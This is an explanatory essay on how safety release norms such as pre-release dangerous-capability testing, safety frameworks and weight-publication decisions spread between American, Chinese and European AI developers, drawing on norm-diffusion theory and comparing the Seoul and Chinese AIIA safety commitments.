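# How safety release norms spread between AI developers in rival jurisdictions

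## What counts as a safety release norm?

A safety release norm is a shared expectation about what a responsible developer of artificial intelligence (AI) does before and when it releases a model. The most important norms concern the strongest general-purpose models, which write text, produce software and carry out tasks on a computer. Since 2023, many developers of these models have published written safety commitments, tested their models for dangerous capabilities and reported the results. Some have delayed or restricted a release. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have all adopted some of these practices, although their governments compete over the technology. It is still unclear how similar the companies' practices are and what made them similar.

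### Norms, laws, habits and standards

Scholars of international relations mostly use the definition in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which calls a norm "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". *What Isn't a Norm?* (Jurkovich, 2019) breaks this into an actor, a particular action, and a sense that the actor ought to perform it. A community has to share the expectation, and it has to be specific enough for people to identify a violator. "A company that builds a highly capable model ought to test it for dangerous capabilities before releasing it" is specific enough. (A dangerous capability is an ability to help cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon.) "AI should be safe" is too general because it doesn't specify who should do what, and Jurkovich would call it a moral principle.

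A habit is something people commonly do without anyone thinking they ought to. In Jurkovich's example, most American adults drink coffee in the morning, but nobody shames those who don't. Similarly, developers usually publish benchmark scores on launch day, but leaving them out would puzzle people more than offend them.

Conduct that people praise but do not demand is harder to distinguish from conduct that a norm requires. Jurkovich notes that people admire a friend who gives to charity but do not scold one who gives nothing. Praise is therefore poor evidence of a norm, as is a company's own statement that it did the right thing. Jurkovich instead treats criticism or some other social penalty for failing to comply as both necessary and sufficient evidence. This is a demanding test for AI. If one company is praised for withholding a model, and nobody complains when a rival releases an equally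 capable one, then by this test no norm required withholding it. The test cannot detect a norm that everyone obeys, because there are no violations for observers to react to.

Unlike a law, a norm exists only if people believe in it. The two often overlap, however. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, points out that many professional norms in computing began as best practices and only later entered the law. AI safety policies followed the same path. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR. California's Senate Bill 53 then required large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow such a policy. Once a law like this applies, a published policy no longer shows whether the company accepts the norm or is only obeying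 the law.

A technical standard sets out how to do something, such as run and score a test, in enough detail for others to check the result. A standard doesn't oblige anyone to follow it by itself, but a norm of using it can develop. Finnemore's example is the voluntary cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework's wide adoption helped organisations signal their intentions and build trust with suppliers and governments.

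Finnemore also argues that the pressure to conform comes from identifying with a group, so anyone who says that a norm exists has to specify the group. This complicates claims about rivals, because a laboratory in Hangzhou may see itself as part of a worldwide community of leading AI developers, a national industry, or both, and those groups may expect different things of it.

### The release of one model

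Developers work on an AI model for months before deciding whether to release it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes the steps. Developers train the model on enormous quantities of data, then refine its behaviour with further training, testing as they go. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat window and filters that block harmful requests, and release the result. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system that OpenAI built around it.

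On 15 October 2026, the American company Meta released the model Muse Spark Open. Its short announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), touches on every point at which a norm can apply.

Testing comes first. Meta evaluated the model for the most severe risks under its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Norms about testing can cover which dangers a developer looks for, how hard it tries to bring out dangerous behaviour, and whether outsiders take part.

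The developer then decides whether to release the model. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds Meta had set in its own framework. Under a norm for this decision, developers would hold a model back or add safeguards when the test results are bad enough.

The developer also has to decide who gets access. It can keep a model to itself, offer it inside an app, or sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. It can also let customers adjust the model, or give them the whole model. Some developers use staged release, widening access in steps and adding tests or safeguards between them. Meta instead made Muse Spark Open available to everyone on the same day, through seven API platforms and as a download. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reports that under the licence,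 companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta, and users must accept rules on acceptable use. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence.

Whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a separate decision, and Meta's choice varied from model to model in 2026. In April it launched the first Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot from its earlier strategy. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), would not say whether it would publish the weights. A few days before Muse Spark Open came out, Meta unveiled a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely the older Muse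 Spark 1.2 with extra safety training.

As for disclosure, Meta published a model card on release day. A model card, which other companies call a system card, reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Meta promised the full evaluation report for later, so people could download the model before they could read the complete account of its testing, an order that would matter less for a closed model.

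### Open and closed weights

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to requests. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion of them. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, so customers can only send it requests. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. Many people call such models "open source", and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two terms because most developers who publish weights do not also publish the training code and data.

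Open weights have benefits. Universities and small companies that could never afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model can still study and adapt one. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patient records in the building. More outsiders can also look for flaws in the model.

Once a developer publicly releases a model's weights, nobody can take them back. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, the developer can fix it for every user at once, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove the files, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual wrongdoers, but people who already hold copies can keep them and pass them on.

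Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. A user can retrain one on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the download does not include the filters that surround a hosted model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training with this in mind. In the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta also recommends that deployers add their own guardrails.

For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should run the same tests that closed models get and also test what the model can do after someone has tampered with it. OpenAI did something like this in August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models. It trained versions of them for misuse and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. How well any such test predicts what determined attackers will manage is still uncertain.

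Another approach is to ask about marginal risk, meaning how much danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This question is sensible for a single release but can mislead when asked repeatedly, because small increases that were each acceptable at the time can add up to a large one. It also ties each developer's decision to what its rivals have already published.

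A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public, so the order of release steps matters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026 as a service on its own computers. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that the company planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that it did so that day. Moonshot therefore had about ten days in which it could still decide to withhold the weights. This counts as a staged release only if the company used that time for testing or for adding safeguards.

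### The developers and the public bodies

Four of the main Western developers keep the weights of their best models private: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). OpenAI made a partial exception with its gpt-oss models, its first open-weight release since 2019. Meta became known for its open-weight Llama models and now makes both open-weight and closed models. The French company Mistral has mostly published its weights, though in mid-October 2026 Lambert noted that it had announced Mistral Large 4 but not yet released the model's weights.

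Chinese developers mostly publish their models' weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) profiles four of them: DeepSeek, the Hangzhou startup whose R1 model shook American stock markets in January 2025; the technology group Alibaba, which makes Qwen; Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which makes GLM; and Moonshot, which makes Kimi. Chinese developers have continued to publish weights as their models have grown stronger. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one independent index in July 2026, Xinhua reported, and in November People's Daily reported that Moonshot had released the full weights of the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is a partial exception. *Beyond DeepSeek* counts it among the developers of open models, but the company has offered its flagship Doubao models mainly as a hosted service.

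Chinese and American companies have both changed their approach to openness, although Chinese state media present a contrast between an open China and a closed West. The Chinese search company Baidu defended closed models for years, then opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Less than a year later, Meta moved partly toward closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute Chinese openness to several causes, including government support, the credibility that researchers gain abroad, and pressure from competitors that had already opened their models.

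A few other organisations come up repeatedly:

- The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US government's main body for testing AI.
- China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) is an association of companies and research institutes that organised a set of voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.
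- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under China's industry ministry and has a leading role in the alliance.
- TC260 is the Chinese national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, including those for AI.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator, with which companies register generative AI services before offering them to the public.
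- Concordia AI is a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and reports on it in China.

### Promises, tests and release decisions

Evidence about safety release norms comes from what developers promise, what they test and publish, and what they release. Promises are the easiest to count. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All twelve frameworks described safeguards for deployed models, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment.

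Developers that make the same written promise may still act differently, because these promises are conditional and the company that makes the promise usually decides whether the condition holds. Suppose two developers both pledge not to release a model whose risks are severe. One sets a low threshold for severe risk, tests thoroughly and holds its model back, while the other sets a high threshold, tests lightly and publishes the weights. Both have kept their promises, and an outsider could learn why the outcomes differed only from their test reports, if they publish any.

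A developer may also make a promise it does not intend to keep. Jurkovich cites work arguing that some states ratify human rights treaties with no plan to comply, and Finnemore mentions that Saudi Arabia is a signatory to the convention against discrimination against women. Decoupling means adopting a norm on paper without changing practice, and a list of signatures cannot reveal it.

Release decisions need just as much care, because safety is rarely the only motive. A company that keeps its weights private is also protecting an expensive asset. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within three days of launching Kimi K3, and Krywko points out that publishing the weights could spread the model well beyond the company's own machines. Neither choice is much evidence of a norm on its own. A decision is better evidence when the developer gave something up to make it, as when a company with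 a finished model and waiting customers holds the model back and cites its test results as the reason.

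## How do norms spread, and how can the mechanisms be told apart?

A company that holds back a finished model may be acting on its own test results, a rival's example, a regulator's wishes or a customer's demands. Political scientists face the same problem in explaining why many governments adopt the same policy within a few years, as do sociologists in explaining why organisations in one field become similar. Both have proposed possible causes and some ways to test for each.

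### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the rise of a norm into three stages with different actors and motives. In the first, emergence, a few people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. For example, the rule that armies must treat medics and the wounded as neutral goes back to a campaign by Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Norm entrepreneurs mostly act from empathy, altruism or belief in the idea. They need an organisation to work from, and its other work affects what they can promote. At the World Bank, economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. AI companies may have a similar bias, since a risk that nobody knows how to measure is hard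 to write into a testing policy.

A norm's emergence ends at a tipping point, after which governments adopt it even without a campaign at home. In past cases, the tipping point rarely came before about a third of all states had adopted the norm. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including some with no such pressure. The norm against land mines spread much faster. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 had accepted the treaty that December.

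Some adopters matter more than others, and Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state's support. Britain and France produced land mines, so their support in mid-1997 counted for more than that of a country with no mines. The United States refused to join the treaty banning mines, and the norm spread anyway. Holdouts may do more damage to safety release norms. A country that gives up mines makes some people safer whatever other countries do, but a developer that withholds a dangerous model achieves little if another developer publishes the weights of an equally dangerous one.

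The second stage is the cascade, in which governments, campaigners and international organisations praise those who comply and criticise those who don't, sometimes with material rewards or penalties. Governments respond because they want to belong to the group and to look legitimate to other states and their own citizens, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. If so, governments that are unsure of their standing should be the keenest adopters. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research that gives this as the reason Japan was more open than Germany to international norms about refugees.

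In the last stage, internalization, people follow the norm without thinking about it. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote, for example. Professional training helps norms reach this stage because it teaches values along with techniques, and repetition helps too. Many norms never get this far. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the temperance movement never reached a tipping point.

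The theory becomes circular if adoption is both the evidence for a norm and the thing the norm explains. Finnemore and Sikkink avoid this by looking for norms in what people say about their conduct. American officials kept landmines in South Korea but felt obliged to justify doing so, which they would not have felt without a norm against landmines. Similarly, a company's excuse for skipping a safety report can be better evidence of a norm than another company's published report.

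### A threshold example

Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars had not explained why norms tip or how to predict tipping. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold models of riots and other collective behaviour provide a simple explanation. In these models, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person does.

Suppose blocs A and B each have five AI developers. The five in bloc A adopt a safety practice once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others have adopted it, respectively. The five in bloc B need 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each developer counts an adopter in its own bloc as one and an adopter in the rival bloc as w, which ranges from 0 (the rival bloc is ignored) to 1 (both blocs count equally).

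All five developers in Bloc A adopt without outside influence. The developer with threshold 0 adopts first, which is enough for the developer with threshold 1 to adopt, and so on. Developers in Bloc B then see five foreign adopters, which together count as 5w.

| Developer in bloc B | Adopters it needs | What it counts when its turn comes | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 5w | w ≥ 0.4 |
| B2 | 3 | 5w + 1 | w ≥ 0.4 |
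| B3 | 4 | 5w + 2 | w ≥ 0.4 |
| B4 | 5 | 5w + 3 | w ≥ 0.4 |
| B5 | 6 | 5w + 4 | w ≥ 0.4 |

If w is at least 0.4, B1 adopts the norm and the other four developers in bloc B follow in turn. If w is 0.39, B1 counts only 1.95 adopters and nobody in bloc B adopts, even though half of all developers already have, well above the one-third mark. A worldwide tipping point is therefore a poor guide to whether a norm will spread between two groups that give less weight to each other's adoptions.

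The number of adopters is also a poor measure of influence across the rivalry. Raising w from 0.39 to 0.41 barely changes the degree of influence but increases the number of adopters from zero to five. Above 0.4, more influence changes only when developers adopt. B1 waits for all five developers in bloc A to adopt if w is 0.4, for four if it is 0.5, and for only two if it is 1.

A small change in one developer's threshold matters just as much. If the second developer in bloc A needs two earlier adopters instead of one, only the first company ever adopts, whatever the value of w. Adoption can also unravel. Suppose all ten have adopted, w is 0.45, and the last adopter in bloc A drops the practice for reasons of its own. B5 now counts 5.8 adopters but needs 6, so it drops out too, followed by B4, B3, B2 and B1. A developer that restrains itself only while its rivals do is exposed to this kind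 of reversal.

A government can produce the same outcome without foreign influence. Let w be 0, and suppose the government of bloc B compels its two most reluctant developers, B4 and B5, to adopt. B1 then sees the two adopters it needs and adopts, after which B2 sees three and adopts, and B3 sees four and adopts. If the government instead compels the two most willing developers, B1 and B2, B3 sees only two adopters and the practice spreads no further. This assumes that companies count a compelled adopter the same as a voluntary one, which they may not.

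Bloc B ends up with five adopters in either case, but the order of adoption would show which cause was at work. The most willing developers adopt first when they are following foreign examples, while the most reluctant adopt first under this law.

Real developers don't have fixed thresholds that anyone can look up, and w probably varies by practice. A company might take a rival's method for testing models seriously but ignore the rival's decisions about when to release them. The weight could be negative if a developer rejects a practice because the other side promotes it.

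### Why one developer's choice affects another's

A threshold gives the number of others that must adopt first, but it doesn't explain why their choices matter. In *Introduction*, which opens a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decisions. To show diffusion, a researcher has to rule out that each government decided on its own. Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms (coercion, competition, learning and emulation), and *Transnational diffusion*, a later review of the field, uses the same four.

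Sociologists studying organisations reached a similar list. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes coercive, mimetic and normative processes that make the organisations in a field increasingly similar. Neither list fits AI developers exactly, so it helps to separate the demands of a developer's own government from those of foreign customers, and to treat the wish for approval as its own mechanism. The resulting five mechanisms are emulation, learning, reputation, regulation and market access.

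Emulation means adopting a practice because respected or successful peers have it, without first checking that it works. DiMaggio and Powell link growing similarity between organizations to uncertainty about goals and technology, both of which are very uncertain in AI safety. Emulation can spread a practice even among very different countries. Simmons and colleagues describe research which found that all countries expanded mass schooling between 1950 and 1970, whatever their ideology or level of development, once schooling became known as the key to growth and democracy.

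Learning means adopting a practice because others' experience is evidence that it works. Ideally, a decision-maker starts with a rough belief and revises it after observing what happened elsewhere. In practice, decision-makers take shortcuts, paying most attention to dramatic successes and to the experience of people they already talk to, so they can learn something false.

Governments can also learn selectively. Simmons and colleagues summarise a study by Lee and Strang of rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s. These governments acted on evidence that cuts had helped other economies and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. Economists had already defined downsizing as the solution, so governments noticed the evidence that supported it. This kind of learning is close to emulation. To tell the two apart, a researcher can look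 at what adopters do when the evidence turns against a practice.

Reputation means adopting a practice to win approval or avoid public criticism. It differs from emulation because it needs an audience. In *Social States* (2008), Johnston examined why states sometimes cooperate when doing so does not serve their material power, using China's record in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000. The book separates three processes. In mimicry, diplomats copy other members to cope with an unfamiliar institution. Under social influence, they conform for praise or status and may privately disagree. Persuasion changes their minds.

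These distinctions apply well to a Chinese laboratory publishing its first safety report. Its staff may have copied the format because leading laboratories use it, wanted credit abroad, or become convinced that the tests matter. The first report could look the same in all three cases. Chinese laboratories can also influence Western ones, so anyone claiming diffusion has to show which side adopted the norm first.

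Regulation and market access both involve pressure from someone with power over the developer. Simmons and colleagues say that to show coercion caused a policy, a researcher must identify who applied the pressure, show that they wanted this policy, and trace how they applied it. If pressure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) caused the changes, for example, the countries that changed policy should be those that depended most on its money.

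When a norm spreads through regulation, the pressure comes from the developer's own government, even if it passes no law. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* describes a case that DiMaggio and Powell observed at WNET, New York's public television station. The Reagan administration had slashed the federal funding WNET relied on, and the station felt pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. An AI company that expects a safety law, or depends on government contracts, may act the same way.

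Norms spread through market access when foreign customers, platforms or authorities make a practice a condition of doing business. The nearest equivalent in Simmons and colleagues' list is competition. They report a study of bilateral investment treaties, which give foreign investors better legal protection. Developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their main competitors for trade and investment had done so, while a shared region, language or colonial history made no detectable difference. For AI, this suggests that developers watch companies selling to the same customers more closely than they watch the most famous laboratory. Companies that sell in a large market can also carry its rules abroad. Competition can also destroy norms, because the first government to cut taxes or regulation puts pressure on others to follow.

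DiMaggio and Powell's normative process, which they associate with professions, doesn't belong to any one of these mechanisms. Stanford Graduate School of Business explains that companies become more alike as their industry professionalises and employees move between them. A safety researcher who changes jobs may bring evidence that a test works, or only the habit of running it.

### When the adopters are companies

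Most of this research is about governments, and companies differ from governments in ways that affect the theory. Most obviously, a company is subject to a government's laws. A state that refuses a treaty can face criticism or sanctions, while a developer that breaks its own country's law faces fines or worse. Coercion between states is often hard to prove. Legal coercion of a company is easier to trace because statutes are public and dated, though informal pressure from officials is much harder to document.

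There are also far fewer leading developers than states. If twelve companies count as leading developers, one-third is four, and a single company's decision moves the total by about eight percentage points. The group also changes quickly as new companies appear and others merge or stop training large models, so the share that follows a norm can rise or fall without any company changing its policy. A newcomer that builds one of the world's best models can become a critical adopter within a year.

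Companies and governments answer to different audiences. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a government cares about foreign approval partly because its own citizens judge it by what other countries say. A developer worries about what customers, employees, investors and officials think of it. Campaigners can also pressure a company without persuading any state, as environmental activists did when they pressed McDonald's to give up its clamshell containers.

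A company that serves both Chinese and foreign customers may find that its audiences disagree, and it can then tell each one something different. The language in which it publishes a commitment can therefore help show who the commitment is for. A document that exists only in Chinese is more likely to be aimed at a domestic audience.

Finally, companies keep secrets. A developer runs tests on its own computers and may have commercial reasons for hiding how it ran them, whereas ratifying a treaty is a public act, and foreign governments and the press watch what the state does afterwards.

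### Localization and decoupling

Developers may also change a norm as they adopt it, a possibility the mechanisms so far leave out. Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004), a study of regional institutions in Asia, finds that outright acceptance and rejection are both less common than localization, in which local people rebuild a foreign norm to fit their existing beliefs and identity. Local beliefs often belong to a legitimate order of their own and affect which foreign ideas people accept, so Acharya objects to the assumption that good global norms have to overcome bad local ones.

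A Chinese developer might adopt the structure of an American safety framework, including its list of dangers and thresholds, and add the risks that its own government cares about most. An American developer could do the same with a Chinese practice. This makes diffusion harder to detect, because the more a company adapts a norm, the less its document resembles the original. Different wording is therefore weak evidence that two companies acted independently. Shared structure can be stronger evidence that a norm spread between them, especially if it includes an unusual choice that local conditions do not explain.

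*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers an explanation for decoupling, the gap between an organisation's formal structure and what it actually does. It argues that many formal structures reflect society's rules about how a rational organisation should look. Adopting them brings an organisation legitimacy and resources and improves its chance of survival, whether or not they help with the work. When the rules conflict with the work, the paper argues, the organisation separates its formal structure from its practice. An AI company, for example, could have a safety committee that meets regularly but has never delayed a release.

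Decoupling is not always dishonest. Simmons and colleagues cite research by Strang and Chang on treaties in which governments guaranteed welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but welfare spending rose only in developed countries, because the others lacked the resources to comply. Similarly, a small developer may sincerely promise to test for biological risks but lack the specialists and computing capacity to do it well. One way to check for this is to see whether compliance improves as the company grows richer.

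Decoupling also doesn't have to last. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that much advocacy consists of pointing out the gap between words and actions, and critics can quote a written promise when they do this. How often such criticism changes what AI developers do is an empirical question.

### What each mechanism predicts

These theories imply different patterns of adoption among AI developers. The last row of the table shows the alternative to diffusion, in which developers respond separately to the same hazard.

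| Mechanism | Timing | Wording | Who adopts first | Depth of compliance | When the pressure ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Soon after a prestigious peer adopts, before anyone knows whether the practice works | Close to the peer's, including parts that suit the adopter badly | Developers that look up to the peer or feel unsure of their own standing | Strong on visible features, weak on the method behind them | Developers keep the practice until the peer drops it or loses prestige |
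| Learning | After an incident, a test result or a successful trial elsewhere | The developer's own, with reference to the evidence | Developers that face the same problem and have experts to judge the evidence | Deep where the evidence is strong | Developers keep the practice unless new evidence counts against it |
| Reputation | Around summits, product launches and episodes of criticism | Broad and easy to quote | Well-known developers and newcomers seeking recognition | Deepest where outsiders can check | Compliance weakens as attention moves elsewhere |
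| Regulation | Around legal deadlines or signals from officials, with many domestic developers moving together | Close to the law or official standard | Developers that the law covers, or that depend most on the government | As deep as the authority can verify | Compliance falls after repeal, unless it has become routine |
| Market access | Before a developer enters a foreign market or signs a large customer | Close to the foreign buyer's or authority's requirements | Developers with the most foreign business at stake | Deeper for products sold abroad than at home | Compliance falls when the developer leaves the market |
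| Separate responses to a shared hazard | As each developer's models become capable enough | Independent, though technical terms may overlap | Developers with the most capable models | In proportion to the hazard each one finds | Developers stop when the hazard is gone |

Some of these predictions distinguish the mechanisms better than others. Emulation predicts that a company will adopt a norm just after a famous rival does, but learning and reputation can produce the same timing. A difference between a company's domestic and foreign products is more informative, because market access explains it more easily than emulation does. The best test is often whether a practice continues after the pressure ends. If a government repeals a reporting rule and companies keep publishing equally detailed reports, the rule was not the only thing sustaining the practice.

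Thorough compliance does not prove that a company believes in a norm. A strict regulator can force it on a reluctant company, and a company that believes in the norm can fall short because its budget is small. A developer gives better evidence of belief when it does more than anyone can verify or demand.

### Obstacles to inference

Max Weber pointed out that people who put up their umbrellas when a shower starts are not imitating one another. Diffusion researchers call such an event a common shock. For AI developers, the shock could be a new capability. Models in different countries often improve at a similar pace, so two laboratories may discover within weeks of each other that their models can help with cyberattacks. If both then add safeguards, it looks to outsiders as if one copied the other. Z.ai's delay of its GLM-5.3 model is a case to test for a common shock, since the company may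 have followed another developer's example or reacted to its own model's capabilities.

Economists and political scientists have argued over the same problem in explaining why countries opened their economies. Frieden and Rogowski, whose work Simmons and colleagues discuss, pointed to cheaper transport and communication, which raised the cost of staying closed everywhere. Garrett and Lange replied that a shared cause could not by itself explain why countries had opened at very different speeds and to different degrees. They argued that domestic interests and institutions shaped how each country responded. Variation among adopters is therefore evidence against a simple common shock, but it doesn't prove that they influenced one another.

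Timing alone does little to distinguish copying from a common shock, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher initially considers the two equally likely to explain why two developers adopted the same precaution. Suppose also that the developers would adopt it within a month of each other 60 percent of the time under copying and 50 percent of the time under a common shock. Learning that they did adopt it within a month of each other raises the probability of copying from 50 percent to only about 55 percent.

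Now suppose the later policy repeats an odd feature of the earlier one, which would happen 40 percent of the time under copying and 5 percent of the time under a common shock. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability of copying rises to about 91 percent. We still can't tell whether the second company was emulating or learning, and the comparison holds only if the companies did not both take the feature from a third document, such as a draft standard.

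Developers that the shock missed provide a useful test of the common-shock explanation. If a company with a much weaker model adopts the precaution just after the leader does, the hazard in its own model can't be the reason. A rival's example also probably mattered if a company found the hazard in its own model but did nothing until the rival acted.

The small number of cases makes the mechanisms harder to tell apart. Simmons and colleagues had two decades of data from a world that came to have roughly 200 states, enough to test one mechanism while controlling for the others. Only a dozen or so companies have published safety frameworks, and some adopted them at the same summit or under the same law, so there are fewer than a dozen independent observations. The alternative is to reconstruct individual decisions step by step, as most historians of norms do. That method can show how one company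 reached a decision, but it gives little idea of how typical the company is.

Several mechanisms can operate at once. Simmons and colleagues note that the IMF promoted free markets coercively when it attached conditions to loans, but that governments may also have followed its advice because they respected its economists. An AI company might copy a rival's safety report because it expects a law, admires the rival and wants a foreign bank as a customer. Asking which was the real reason may be a mistake if any one of them would have been enough. The mix can also change over time. Women's suffrage spread through domestic campaigns before 1930 and mainly through international influence afterwards, so an average over the whole period would describe neither part accurately.

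Stated motives are among the least reliable evidence, though the most tempting to use. A developer that says it delayed a model for safety may have needed more time to fix the product, and one that blames a regulator may have wanted the rule. Simmons and colleagues mention Vreeland's argument that governments often accept IMF loans because they want an outsider to impose conditions on them. Executives could have similar reasons to welcome a law that forces their own colleagues, or their competitors, to test more carefully.

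A public explanation shows what its author thinks an audience will accept, which helps researchers find out whether a norm exists. Internal documents and statements made before the decision are better evidence of motive, but outsiders rarely see the documents. Without them, a researcher can still check whether the company kept up a burdensome precaution after the people it might have been trying to please stopped monitoring it.

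## Have Chinese and Western developers made the same promises?

Most leading AI developers have signed at least one of two sets of voluntary safety commitments. The main Western companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but only three Chinese companies have joined them. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic equivalent organised by the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). Both groups promised to test their models, put someone in charge of managing risks, and tell the public what their models can and cannot do. Only the Seoul signatories promised to withhold a model if they could not make it safe enough.

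### The two texts, clause by clause

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, signed by 16 companies, on 21 May 2024. In the official text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024), each company agreed to decide in advance how much severe risk would be intolerable. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, quotes the strictest clause, under which a company must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below its threshold. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining all this, and were expected to do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

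The China AI Industry Alliance text (2024) contains six commitments, covering safety teams, model testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research. Both texts mention red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it can go wrong.

| Subject | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | AIIA commitments (December 2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" | Weakened |
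| Not deploying | Hold the model back if risk stays above the threshold | No such promise | Dropped |
| Red-teaming | Look for severe and novel threats | Test before each release or update, with priority on reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Kept, with a new focus |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure | Redirected and expanded |
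| Transparency | Publish a safety framework; report capabilities and limitations | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks | Kept, without the framework |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" | Added |

The AIIA commitments don't require a company to do anything when a model crosses a baseline. A company could set a baseline, find that its new model exceeds it, write down some planned mitigations and publish the weights the same week without breaking any of the six commitments. The Chinese wording is even looser than the English. It calls for baselines that "fit actual needs", and each company decides what its needs are.

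The security clauses differ partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. AIIA signatories promised to detect poisoned training data, encrypt customers' data and regularly try to break into their own systems. These precautions make sense for a company that sells AI to banks and hospitals, but they have little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The text does not mention protecting weights from theft, which would matter less to companies that publish their weights anyway.

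The Seoul commitments have no equivalent of the open-source clause, although several Seoul signatories also publish model weights. The clause covers the kind of release that most leading Chinese developers make. But it does not define "appropriate", so a company could satisfy it with anything from a short usage policy to months of tests on tampered copies of the model.

### Copying or localization?

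The Chinese text almost certainly drew on foreign documents. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar promises and sometimes identical language in the Chinese text and the Seoul commitments, and concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones. The organisers were also reading American safety policies. When the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) asked signatories to report on their progress in early 2025, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025).

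Some of the shared items are older than the Seoul text. The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading American companies in 2023 already included red-teaming, public reports on capabilities and limitations, and a promise to use AI to address society's greatest challenges. That last promise is unusual in a safety pledge, so its reappearance in both the Seoul and AIIA texts suggests borrowing. It doesn't show whether the Chinese drafters took it from the Seoul text or from the White House commitments.

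The drafters' omissions are harder to explain as copying. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the Chinese government was counting on AI for economic growth and wanted to reassure companies after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry. Singer also argues that a policy idea lasts longer in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots. China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. On this account, the AIIA commitments adapted an international norm to make it legitimate in China.

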